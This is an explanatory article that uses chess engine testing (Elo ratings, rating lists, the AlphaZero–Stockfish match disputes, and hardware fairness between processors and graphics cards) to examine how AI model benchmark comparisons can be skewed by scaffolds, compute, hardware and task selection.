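# What chess engine testing teaches about fair comparisons of AI capabilities

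## What is a chess engine test, and what is an AI capability comparison?

Chess engine testing measures how strongly one chess-playing program plays compared with another. Hobbyists and programmers, mostly volunteers, have done it for more than forty years and have encountered most of the ways such a comparison can go wrong. For example, one program may have a faster computer, more time, better-prepared openings, or just a lucky run of games. Companies that build AI models now publish comparisons too, usually as a table showing what share of a set of tasks each model solves. These comparisons can go wrong in much the same ways, but the same remedies may not work, because a language model repairing software is not much like an engine playing chess.

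### The engine and its conditions

An engine is the part of a chess program that chooses the moves. A separate interface sends it the position and the time left on the clock, and the engine sends back a move. Most engines now use the same message format, so a tester can connect any two of them to one referee program and leave them to play each other overnight.

A chess engine typically chooses a move by searching. It works through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Deeper searching generally produces better moves, so an engine's results depend on a lot besides the quality of its code.

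A faster processor lets an engine examine more positions per second. The time control sets how long a player can think over a game, a block of moves or a single move, and more time also lets the engine examine more positions. Hash memory stores positions the engine has already examined, so it doesn't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

Engines can also draw on answers worked out beforehand. An opening book is a stored set of opening moves. An engine that plays from its own book saves time on its clock and can steer the game toward positions that suit it. Testers instead use books to start both engines from a chosen position and to vary that position from game to game. When only a few pieces are left, an engine with access to endgame tablebases can look up the right move. These tables hold the perfect-play result of every such position, and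 complete ones exist for up to seven pieces.

Some engines can also ponder, which means calculating during the opponent's turn. The engine predicts the opponent's move and starts working on its reply. If the prediction is right, it has gained extra time. But if both engines share a processor core, the pondering engine takes computing time from the one whose turn it is, so testers with a single computer usually switch pondering off.

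### The Elo scale

Testers express strength in Elo, a rating scale named after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who designed it for human players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d*, the player's predicted average score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so the expected score is 1/1.562, or about 64%. Over 100 games, that could mean 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses, or 64 wins and 36 losses, because the formula does not specify how many games end in draws. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and the games are then so one-sided that testers learn little from them. Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer group, tells its testers to avoid pairings with gaps of about that size.

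Testers mostly use the formula in reverse, to convert a score into a rating difference. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for engine programmers, gives a typical example. A new version of an engine played 4,186 games against the old one, winning 1,197, losing 1,030 and drawing 1,959. Its average score was 52.0%, which corresponds to a lead of 13.87 Elo, with a margin of error of 7.58 either way. Engine programmers routinely look for improvements of this size, which are too small to notice by watching a few games.

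An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of games that produced it. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess that rearrange the starting pieces. The 264-point difference arises because the lists have different opponents and different zero points. Pohl, who runs a separate list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates the other engines relative to it. He also warns that no engine rating is a realistic human rating.

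The scale can also give a rough estimate of how much hardware matters. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated the same version of the engine Arasan at 3524 on a newer AMD machine and 3439 on an older Intel one. That 85-point gap predicts a 62% score for the newer machine against the older one. The ratings rested on only 160 and 361 games, so the exact gap is unreliable, but an advantage of roughly that size would far outweigh the 14-point improvement in the programmer's example.

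### What engine tests are for

People test engines for different reasons, and the conditions they choose follow from the reason.

A rating list is a published ranking meant to cover a wide range of engines, computed from many games under stated conditions. According to *SSDF* (2012), the Swedish association published its first list in a computer chess magazine in 1984, and no other list has run as long. Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates CCRL to 2005. Although CCRL is a hobby project, one of its lists, described in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), covers 562 programs and 808,907 games. On CCRL's main list, any two engines may play each other only 30 times, and the ranking comes from pooling all the results.

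SSDF rates a program as a whole package, while CCRL comes closer to isolating the engine. SSDF gives each program a separate computer, leaves pondering on and usually lets it play from its own opening book, roughly as an owner might use it at home. CCRL's testers switch off the engines' own books, give both sides the same general one, and exclude any engine whose book cannot be switched off. They also adjust the thinking time to the speed of each tester's computer.

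The package approach doesn't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the program. For example, in SSDF's testing, a dedicated chess computer called the Revelation II Anniversary Edition came out 253 points ahead of the ordinary Revelation II tested earlier. The newer machine had updated hardware and also ran a different program, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. That matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know which program is better, but hardly at all to somebody deciding which machine to buy.

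A tournament has the narrower aim of finding the strongest system among its entrants. The best-known one for engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose organisers also want a live broadcast of long, high-quality games. Engines climb through divisions, and the top two play a 100-game final. Each finalist plays both colours of 50 set openings, so neither engine benefits from a starting position that favours White. Testers call the two games from each opening a game pair. Several years ago, around its fourteenth season, TCEC allowed each engine up to 43 processor cores and 16,384 megabytes of hash memory, compared with the 128 or 256 megabytes that CCRL normally allows. Engines built on neural networks, which run best on graphics processors, used a separate machine with two of those processors. The champion was therefore the strongest combination of program and hardware under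 TCEC's rules.

| Condition | SSDF | CCRL, main list | TCEC final, about Season 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each side | 40 moves in 2 hours, then 20 moves an hour | Equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference processor, repeating | 2 hours, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Hardware | Named machines | Testers' own computers, with adjusted clocks | One 44-core server, plus a graphics-processor machine |
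| Openings | Usually the engine's own book | Shared general book, at most 12 moves a side | Set openings, own books removed |
| Pondering | On | Off | Off |

Programmers use development tests to find out whether one change to the code helps. On Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests the engine Stockfish, a developer submits a modified version. Volunteers' computers download the source code of the current and modified versions, compile both, play batches of games between them from a supplied opening book and upload the results. The server keeps a running tally and ends the test once the result is statistically significant, usually according to the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which checks the evidence as games arrive. Because everything except the change is the same on both sides, this is the cleanest comparison in computer chess. It is also the narrowest, because it doesn't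 measure how Stockfish would do against other opponents.

These tests use fast games. In the programmer's example of 4,186 games, each side had eight seconds for the whole game plus a fraction of a second per move, while a TCEC finalist starts with 900 times as much. Most ideas fail. For version 15, Stockfish's developers tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, but the gains from the changes they keep add up. In announcing version 19, they reported a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which corresponds to an average score of about 56%. They also reported that it won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. This ratio sounds far more dramatic than the Elo gain because it leaves out the drawn pairs.

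### How developers compare AI models

The models being compared are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to a request. Many can also use software tools. A tester normally starts comparing two models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Suppose a benchmark contains 500 bugs in real software. For each bug, the model receives the program and a description of what goes wrong, then edits the code, and an automatic test checks whether the bug is gone. Model A fixes 360 and Model B fixes 345. The published table lists their scores as 72% and 69%, and many readers will conclude that A is the better programmer.

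Those two percentages depend on more than the models. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. One scaffold might let the model run the program and read the error messages. Another might have it make five attempts and submit the most promising. The model also uses inference compute, the computation spent while doing a task, which testers often count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model with an allowance of a million tokens per task can try things that a model with 50,000 cannot. If A had the better scaffold or the bigger allowance, its three-point lead might not be evidence that A is the better model. Training also produces a series of checkpoints, or saved states of the model, and the one listed as "Model A" in the table may differ from the version later released under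 that name.

Tables like this appear most often in launch announcements. Customers use them to decide which model to buy or build on. The company publishing the table wants its model to look good, so readers should worry most about an inflated lead.

A dangerous-capability evaluation may use similar tasks and a similar scaffold, but it informs a different decision. It tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as cyberattacks, and the developer or a government uses the result to decide whether the model is safe to release and with what safeguards. A small lead over a rival model matters little for that decision. The worrying error is a score that is too low, because someone else could still find a capability that the testers missed. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, therefore matters much more than in a test meant only to rank products.

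### A proposed correspondence

The conditions that chess testers control have rough counterparts in AI testing. The pairings below are proposals, and some fit better than others.

| Chess engine test | AI comparison | How one side could gain an unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Infrastructure: the chips and software that run the model | Its computations run faster or fail less often |
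| Time control | Inference compute | It gets to work longer on each problem |
| Engine's own opening book | Scaffold | It brings better preparation or tools |
| Starting positions | Tasks | The selection happens to suit it, or it has seen the tasks before |
| Engine version | Checkpoint | The tested version is better than the one people can use |

The analogy between books and scaffolds is probably the loosest in the table. A book supplies finished moves, whereas a scaffold mostly supplies ways of working. An engine can still play chess without its book, but many models could not attempt the task without a scaffold.

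Two weaknesses affect the whole table. Chess games are easy to produce, and there is no limit to how many one can play. Stockfish's volunteers played roughly a billion in the year before version 15. Longer games slow testing down. Pohl needs five days for a run of 3,000, and a single game in the TCEC final can last over four hours. But a tester who wants more evidence can always play more games, from new starting positions if necessary. The software benchmark has 500 tasks. Running it again shows how much the models' results vary between attempts, but it adds no new tasks, and writing good ones takes skilled people a long time.

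The other weakness is that chess is one skill with an exact result. The rules determine who won, and a single number can summarise strength reasonably well. A language model may write good software and give poor medical advice while its rival does the reverse, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight somebody gives each skill. Many useful tasks, such as summarising research, have no exact result, so a person or another model has to judge the answer. The difference from chess is even greater when testing dangerous capabilities. A chess test measures chess strength directly, but breaking into a practice computer network is only a stand-in for what a model could help an attacker do to a real one.

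## What did the two AlphaZero matches show about testing conditions?

In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, announced that its program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and beaten Stockfish without losing a game. Engine testers spent much of the next year arguing about whether the match was fair. DeepMind then published a second, much larger match, under conditions closer to those testers normally use.

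Stockfish at that time scored positions with a formula that programmers had written and tuned, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 a second and used a neural network to estimate which side had the advantage and which moves were worth considering. The network learned from 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of chess.

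### The first match

The announcement rested on a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which reported 100 games against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three with Black. Its average score was 64%, which *truth from zero* (2017) pointed out is a lead of only about 100 Elo.

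Stockfish ran 64 threads, so 64 copies of its search worked on the same position at once, with 1 GB of hash memory. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Each side got exactly one minute for every move, and neither could ponder. Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose these settings to match tournament conditions. But SSDF, CCRL and TCEC all let an engine spend more time on some moves than on others.

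Some accounts of the match contain errors that matter to the argument. ChessBase, a chess software company and news site, reported in *The future is here* that AlphaZero had beaten the "latest and greatest version of Stockfish", but it had played Stockfish 8, which was a year old. A year later, ChessBase wrote that Stockfish had 32 MB of hash memory, when it actually had 1 GB.

AlphaZero's unbeaten record also depended on the games' starting positions. Silver and colleagues ran another 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won more games than it lost overall, but ChessBase noticed that it lost 7 and won 3 with one colour in the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defence.

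### The objections

The best-known criticism came from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the time control and Stockfish's settings. *AlphaZero Chess*, an article by Doggers, includes his full statement.

The first objection was to the time control, which gave both engines a fixed minute for each move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and think longer about them, and the fixed time made that work useless. AlphaZero had no comparable skill to lose. This is probably the most instructive of the objections, because the rule was identical for both engines and still could have weakened Stockfish more.

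Romstad also complained that Stockfish was using more threads than anyone had seriously tested, with far too little hash memory for that number. Gary Linscott calculated on the TalkChess forum that, at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes a position, Stockfish was writing 700 MB every second into a 1 GB table. It was therefore overwriting results almost as soon as it stored them.

H. G. Muller, replying to Linscott, doubted that this mattered much. Muller estimated that a hash table starts to hurt an engine only after the search has overfilled it about ten times, which would take Stockfish 14 seconds. A minute is roughly four times as long, so Stockfish needed two more doublings of memory. Muller estimated that lacking them weakened Stockfish by 5 to 8 Elo per doubling, or 10 to 16 in total.

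In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Vincent Lejeune, who had started that discussion as Vinvin, added two more complaints. The development version of Stockfish at the time was already about 40 Elo stronger than version 8, and Stockfish had no opening book, whereas AlphaZero kept what it had learned about openings in training. Lejeune estimated that correcting the hash, clock, book and version would add 100 Elo, enough to erase AlphaZero's lead. A March 2018 blog post, *Stockfish in a Straitjacket?*, listed the same complaints, along with the absence of endgame tablebases. AlphaZero had no book or tablebases either, though the forum never settled whether a trained network amounts to a book.

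The two programs also ran on very different hardware. AlphaZero played the match on four TPUs, though DeepMind had used more than 5,000 to train it, and Stockfish ran on a machine using 64 threads. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was therefore wrong to say that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like a laptop. Romstad was more careful, calling the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because one program ran on ordinary computers and the other on custom chips that nobody could buy.

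Nobody outside DeepMind could check much of this, because DeepMind had released only ten of the 100 games. Nelson Hernandez, who was involved with TCEC, compared the match to a boxing bout in which one fighter had picked the referee and judges.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, but he didn't say that Stockfish should have won. He also thought that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

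### What the forum testers measured

Several testers tried to measure the effect of these handicaps. None of them had AlphaZero, so they played Stockfish against itself with different settings.

In *AlphaZero Chess test*, fastgm tested the hash objection most directly. He played two copies of Stockfish 8 against each other, one with 16 GB of hash memory and the other with 512 MB. Both ran 31 threads and had one minute per move. The copy with more memory won 51 to 49, a lead of 7 Elo.

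This result is very weak evidence that hash memory hardly matters. Ninety-six of the 100 games were draws, leaving only three wins and one loss for the copy with more memory. If the two settings were equally strong, that copy would still win at least three of four decisive games 5 times in 16. A real advantage of 20 Elo would also fit the result reasonably well. Milos, in the same *AlphaZero Chess test* thread, objected that fastgm's slower computer took longer to fill the hash table, so that even 512 MB was less of a constraint than DeepMind's 1 GB.

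In the same thread, Jouni Uski reported that the effect of hash table size depended on the time control. Uski compared a 64 MB table with a 1 MB table on a single processor core. Oddly, the smaller table did better at a fixed one second per move. The larger one won 112 to 88, a difference of 42 Elo, at 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Uski concluded that fixed time destroys Stockfish's search.

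Another test, which Kai Laskos described in the January 2018 TalkChess thread *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, points the other way. Laskos estimated that Stockfish had needed 128 GB of hash against AlphaZero, and so compared 128 MB with 1 MB on a smaller scale, at a fixed three seconds per move. Over 1,000 games, the larger table was worth 43 Elo, so extra memory can help a lot even when the time per move is fixed. Uski's fixed-time result may have been a fluke, and Uski gave no score for it.

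Laskos expected a smaller effect in the real match, because extra search helps less when an engine already has fast hardware and plenty of time. Estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to around 40 Elo, but the tests used different processors, thread counts, thinking times and versions of Stockfish.

Laskos also tried correcting several handicaps together. The stand-in for AlphaZero was a copy of Stockfish with 12 seconds for each move. It beat a copy with three seconds by 19 wins to 1, with 20 draws. When the weaker copy was given a strong opening book, tablebases and a normal clock with about the same total time, it lost by only 3 wins to 2, with 35 draws.

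The change is large even for matches of 40 games. But Laskos pointed out that the book was especially effective against Stockfish, which was the opponent here. Rasmus Althoff raised a more basic problem with all of these tests: an improvement that helps Stockfish beat Stockfish may not help it beat AlphaZero. Althoff thought Stockfish had misevaluated the positions it lost, and that with more time it would have calculated the same losing moves a bit deeper.

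### The second match

DeepMind's full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), reported a new match of 1,000 games. This time Stockfish 8 used the configuration with which it had won TCEC's ninth season in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
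| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's average score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Time for each side | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases for Stockfish | None reported | Up to six pieces |
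| AlphaZero's hardware during play | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

Stockfish could now manage its own clock. AlphaZero used a much cruder method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

To convert a score *s* into an Elo lead, the formula from the previous section becomes

lead = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The first match gives 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 Elo. The second gives 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52. (ChessBase put the second result at 104 and called it roughly the same as the first, which hides the most interesting thing about it.)

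The 48 Elo difference between the matches may not measure the effect of Stockfish's handicaps in the first one, because the second match also used a different AlphaZero. DeepMind had retrained it, using 16 TPUs instead of 64 to update the network, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) described it as an updated version. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the new network was stronger or weaker.

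The programs also had more time in the second match: 200 minutes each for a game of 80 moves, compared with 80 minutes in the first. With more time, both should make fewer losing mistakes, and the share of draws did rise from 72% to 84%. More draws pull a score toward 50%, even if neither side was handicapped in the first match. AlphaZero's score in the first match may also have been high partly by chance, since 100 games leave a margin of error of more than 30 Elo either way.

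To measure how much the hash memory or the fixed minute per move weakened Stockfish, DeepMind would have had to replay the first match with the same version of AlphaZero and change only that one setting. It published no such match, so the effect of each handicap was never measured separately.

### The further matches

What DeepMind did publish was a series of variations on the second match, and several of them addressed a particular complaint.

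One match used the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, and Pete reported virtually identical results. Stockfish's 40-Elo improvement should have cut AlphaZero's lead from 52 Elo to about 12, but that improvement was measured in fast games against an older version of Stockfish. Much of the gain evidently didn't carry over to long games against a very different opponent.

In another match Stockfish had a strong opening book. One forum member estimated from the published graph that Stockfish's wins with White rose from about 1% to 9%, while its losses rose from 4% to 18%. On those rough figures, its average score with White fell from 48.5% to 45.5%. Pete said the book seemed to help because Stockfish finally won a substantial number of games with White, but his account left out the increase in losses.

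Besides using the book, that match had AlphaZero choose some of its opening moves partly at random, so that the two programs wouldn't repeat the same game. Silver and colleagues noted that this made AlphaZero lose more often. Matthew Lai of DeepMind, speaking personally as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, explained that DeepMind had picked this book because Stockfish itself had generated it. Lai expected critics to find fault with any book DeepMind chose.

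Laskos still had a serious objection to the main result. All 1,000 games began from the normal starting position, and both programs were fairly predictable. If they always played the same moves, and AlphaZero won with White and drew with Black, it would score 75% whether they played 2 games or 2,000, and the extra 1,998 games would add no evidence. The real games were not that repetitive, but the number of games makes the result look more certain than it is.

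The matches from set openings are therefore important. According to *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), which quotes the paper's supplement, DeepMind played 400 games from each of the popular human openings and 100 from each of the 50 openings that TCEC used in its 2016 final. AlphaZero came out ahead from every human opening and in the TCEC set as a whole.

The size of AlphaZero's lead from the TCEC openings is less clear. Laskos gave the score as 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses, a lead of about 31 Elo. Another forum member read the published graph as showing a score of about 57%, or a lead of 49 Elo. Laskos's figures total 100 games, the same number DeepMind released from that match, so they may describe only a sample.

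Laskos also compared AlphaZero's score against Stockfish from the 2016 final's openings with the result of the final itself. Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 9* records that Stockfish 8 beat the engine Houdini 5 in that final by 54½ to 45½, exactly the score Laskos gave for AlphaZero. Rating lists put Stockfish only 30 to 40 Elo above Houdini. Lai replied that many of these openings give one side a large advantage, so the programs trade wins and the stronger one's lead shrinks. Both points seem partly right, and AlphaZero is still ahead, by an amount that depends on the openings.

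### Which objections held up

Later results supported Romstad's statement. Draws became more common, the lead shrank, and the 100 Elo figure obtained under such unusual conditions was a poor guide to results under normal ones. The later results gave less support to Lejeune's stronger claim that better conditions would erase the lead. Stockfish 8 still lost clearly with more memory, tablebases and control of its own clock. It also lost with an opening book, and the newer version of Stockfish lost too.

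DeepMind doesn't seem to have combined all of these improvements in one match. According to Laskos, the Stockfish that used an opening book was still version 8. He was willing to bet that Stockfish 10, released shortly before the paper, would beat the published AlphaZero from the TCEC openings, and DeepMind published no results that rule this out.

Silver and colleagues indirectly answered the hardware objection with matches in which Stockfish kept its full three hours but AlphaZero had only a fraction of that time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. Cutting a program's time is much like slowing down its machine, so even if the TPUs gave AlphaZero five times as much computing power as was fair, it would probably have won without the excess. It is harder to decide how much computing power would have been fair,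 and DeepMind's announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*, offered only a rough comparison between one TPU and a high-end graphics card.

Many people who followed the dispute found the new evidence convincing. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reviewed the earlier complaints and called the result with a tenth of the time "the clincher". AlphaZero's headline lead in the second match was only about half as large as in the first, but it was more persuasive because it was harder to explain away. Sceptics could blame the first result on the clock, the memory or the old version of Stockfish, and no published result could show otherwise, but their explanation now also had to cover a newer Stockfish, an opening book, dozens of other openings and a tenfold cut in AlphaZero's time. DeepMind also kept cutting AlphaZero's time until it lost, at a thirtieth of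 Stockfish's allowance, which showed roughly how large a handicap it took to reverse the result.

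## How can two systems be compared when they run on different hardware?

The hardware dispute over AlphaZero was hard to settle because the two programs needed different kinds of chip. Most engines run on the ordinary processors in home computers, and testers have long been able to compensate for differences in speed between these processors by adjusting the engines' time limits. They have no comparable solution for engines that need different kinds of chip. Tests of AI models raise both problems, and the tester often can't find out what hardware is being used, which is rarely an issue in chess testing.

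### Adjusting the clock

CCRL's volunteers test engines on whatever computers they own. The two engines in a game normally share one computer, so neither has faster hardware. Hardware differences become a problem when CCRL pools everybody's games into one ranking, because an engine searches deeper in 15 minutes on a fast machine than on a slow one, and some engines benefit more than others from the extra depth.

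CCRL therefore gives faster machines less time. Its reference processor is the Intel i7-4770K, a chip from 2013, and every tester aims for the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on that chip. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times explained the procedure in the discussion under *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*, one of Banks's regular announcements:

1. Run the "bench" command in Stockfish 10, which makes the engine search a built-in set of positions.
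2. Check that it searched exactly 3,939,338 positions. Any other number means that the tester has the wrong version.
3. Note the total time in milliseconds. The i7-4770K takes 2,054.
4. Calculate the time control:

minutes for 40 moves = 15 × (benchmark time / 2,054)

A machine 1.5 times as fast as the reference finishes the benchmark in about 1,369 milliseconds, so its engines get 10 minutes for 40 moves. Stockfish 10 running on one core could examine about 1.7 billion positions on either machine in its allotted time. Slower machines get more time, so an older i7-2600K that took 3,010 milliseconds in Ferdy's *CCRL Blitz conditions*, a 2022 forum thread, would get 22 minutes.

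The result is approximate, because many chess interfaces accept only whole minutes. Rounding changes a 15-minute control by about 3% at most, but it mattered more on CCRL's fast list, which at the start of 2020 allowed two minutes for 40 moves. In *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, a forum discussion Guenther Simon started that January, a member called Alayan pointed out that anything from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes would round to two. The top of that range is 67% longer than the bottom. Modern Times replied that the vast majority of engines perform about the same at short and long time controls, and that the fast list was only meant to give a quick estimate.

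The formula also assumes that every engine speeds up as much as Stockfish 10 does. Stockfish 10 scores positions with hand-written rules, but current versions of Stockfish and most of its strongest rivals use small neural networks that run on ordinary processors. Newer processors have instructions that speed up a network's arithmetic and do little for anything else. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* records a test of several Stockfish builds on one Intel server. The build with the newest instructions was 1% faster than the most basic one when Stockfish used hand-written rules, but 28% faster when it used a network. Two processors could therefore tie on CCRL's benchmark even though one runs modern engines much faster.

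The error is probably smaller than that in practice. In 2021 Pohl claimed that neural-network engines gained 25% to 30% more speed on AMD processors than on Intel ones. MMarco (2021) checked this by collecting other users' measurements of Stockfish with its network on and off. With the network on, Stockfish ran at 87% to 88% of its network-off speed on Intel machines and 90% to 94% on AMD machines, a relative difference of about 5%. Pohl conceded that he had instead measured the speed gained by switching from an older build to a newer one. Banks reports in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* that CCRL's testers now use builds with the same set of fast instructions, AVX2, wherever such builds exist.

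CCRL equalises the computing resources available to engines, but lets an engine benefit from using them better. The benchmark runs on one processor core, and an engine that can use several cores may do so on the lists that allow it. Kirill Kryukov, one of the group's organisers, called this ability the engine's own advantage, which its rating should reflect.

The method fails for engines that run on graphics cards. Alayan described two testers with the same graphics card but different processors. Based on the benchmark, the first tester gets two minutes and the second gets three. The engine therefore gets 50% more computation from the second tester, although the cards are identical. Modern Times agreed that "GPU testing is a minefield", and said CCRL had escaped this problem only because it had a single tester with a graphics card.

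### Processors against graphics cards

TCEC can't avoid the problem, because its finals are usually between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a volunteer-built engine based on AlphaZero's principles. Leela runs a large neural network on graphics cards. For Season 28, in 2025, a sponsor supplied a separate machine for each kind of engine. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) lists most of the components, and testers later added estimates of price and power.

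| | Stockfish's machine | Leela's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | 2 AMD EPYC 9754 processors | 8 Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards |
| Cores | 256, running 512 threads | About 174,000, of a much simpler kind |
| Power of main chips | 720 watts | 3,600 to 4,600 watts |
| Other processors | None needed | 2 AMD EPYC 9175F |

In February 2026 the veteran programmer Ed Schröder asked whether the hardware used in Stockfish's matches against Leela was fair. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) noted that Stockfish had won the last six finals against Leela, and compared its 512 threads with Leela's eight cards. Vincent Lejeune replied that Leela had the advantage because it had 174,080 cores. Schröder objected that the two kinds of core aren't comparable, but Lejeune had given the figure to make roughly that point.

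Jonathan Rosenthal compared the hardware by price and power. He put refurbished processors at around $5,000 and the graphics cards at about $2,500 each, or $20,000 for eight. The cards therefore cost at least twice as much as the two processors, depending on whether he meant $5,000 for each processor or for both, and they drew about six times the power. He thought the two kinds of hardware weren't directly comparable, but he could find no measure by which Stockfish's was better. Andreas Matthies rejected the idea that Stockfish's wins pointed to better hardware, likening it to blaming a loss to Usain Bolt on Bolt's shoes.

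Anyone can look up price and power, but neither measures chess-playing capacity, and prices depend on when and where someone buys the parts. In corres's (2019) thread *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, one contributor wanted to count the whole cost of ownership. Leela needs an expensive graphics card but only a cheap processor and motherboard, while Stockfish needs the reverse.

That thread was mainly about a different exchange rate, which Dietrich Kappe had invented after seeing people celebrate Leela's wins over a Stockfish confined to one processor. The Leela ratio takes the AlphaZero match as its standard. Stockfish examined about 875 positions in that match for every one that AlphaZero examined, and the formula multiplies Leela's speed by the same number:

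Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish's positions per second

A graphics card on which Leela examines 40,000 positions a second would therefore be an even match for a computer on which Stockfish examines 35 million. But testers had never agreed that AlphaZero's hardware was fair. The ratio also depends on the software, because a larger network makes Leela examine fewer positions a second, which the formula treats as weaker hardware. Kai Laskos added that the ratio changes with the time control even on the same computer. Kappe himself called it "naive and outdated", though he still thought testers needed some way to compare the two kinds of chip.

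Other proposals have similar problems. In the discussion that began with *about the term of equal hardware* (Blass, 2019), Srdja Matovic listed the number of transistors in TCEC's chips at the time and their clock speeds. Multiplying the two figures happens to make Leela's two graphics cards and Stockfish's two processors almost exactly equal, but this measure doesn't account for what the transistors do. Uri Blass suggested timing each chip on a chess task, such as finding the shortest checkmate, with the best program anyone could write for it. This is probably the soundest idea in principle, but for most tasks nobody knows what the best possible program is.

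In *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?*, another forum member, Ovyron, proposed adjusting the hardware until the engines scored 50% against each other and calling the hardware equal at that point. A member called jp compared this to a handicap race, in which officials put extra weight on the faster horses to get a close finish. The objection seems decisive, because if a tester defines equal hardware as whatever produces an equal score, no engine can turn out to be better than another.

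In *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, Pohl used TCEC's balance of hardware as his standard. He compared the engines' speeds on his own computer with their speeds at TCEC, and found that his processor was too fast relative to his graphics card. So he gave Leela two minutes plus two seconds a move, and Stockfish half as much time. This makes his results more comparable with TCEC's, but it can't make them fairer than TCEC's. The adjustment also matches only the hardware TCEC used at the time, which it later changed.

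TCEC provides the best hardware it can for both kinds of engine, an approach that one person quoted by Chessdom called "best effort". Carlos Canavessi had defended a version of this in Blass's thread. He argued that if every developer is free to use any of the hardware, using it well is part of writing a good engine and nobody has an unfair advantage. That is reasonable for a championship, but we can't tell from the result how much of Stockfish's lead comes from its code.

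Leela had the better hardware by price and power and still lost, so hardware is an unlikely explanation for Stockfish's wins. If Leela had won, the match would have been much weaker evidence about the two programs. The size of Leela's hardware advantage is unclear. Modern Times asked whether Leela plays better on eight cards than on four or two, and if it doesn't, the extra cards don't help it.

Package results are also hard to compare over time. According to *What hardware is used for chess engine games ?*, TCEC changed its processor machine six times in its first 24 seasons. LCZero's own records show that Leela ran on two older A100 cards in the Season 26 final and lost by 31 wins to 17. A different score in Season 28 could have come from better code or newer machines. Andrew Grant contrasted this with Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, which had kept the same processors and graphics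 cards for years. When Leela fell from contending for first place to about fifth in the rapid events there, Grant could attribute the decline to its rivals' software.

### Memory limits in AI tests

An AI benchmark can involve hardware in two places. One set of computers runs the model. If the task is to write and test software, the model also needs a computer to work on, and testers usually provide a container, a walled-off environment with a set share of a machine's memory and processing power. The container can affect results, as a chess engine's machine does, because a model given more memory there can try things that would otherwise fail.

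In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how much differences in hardware matter. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment, which used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

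The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's memory recommendations. Software that runs containers has one setting for the resources it guarantees and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's system followed the same published specification but tolerated such spikes.

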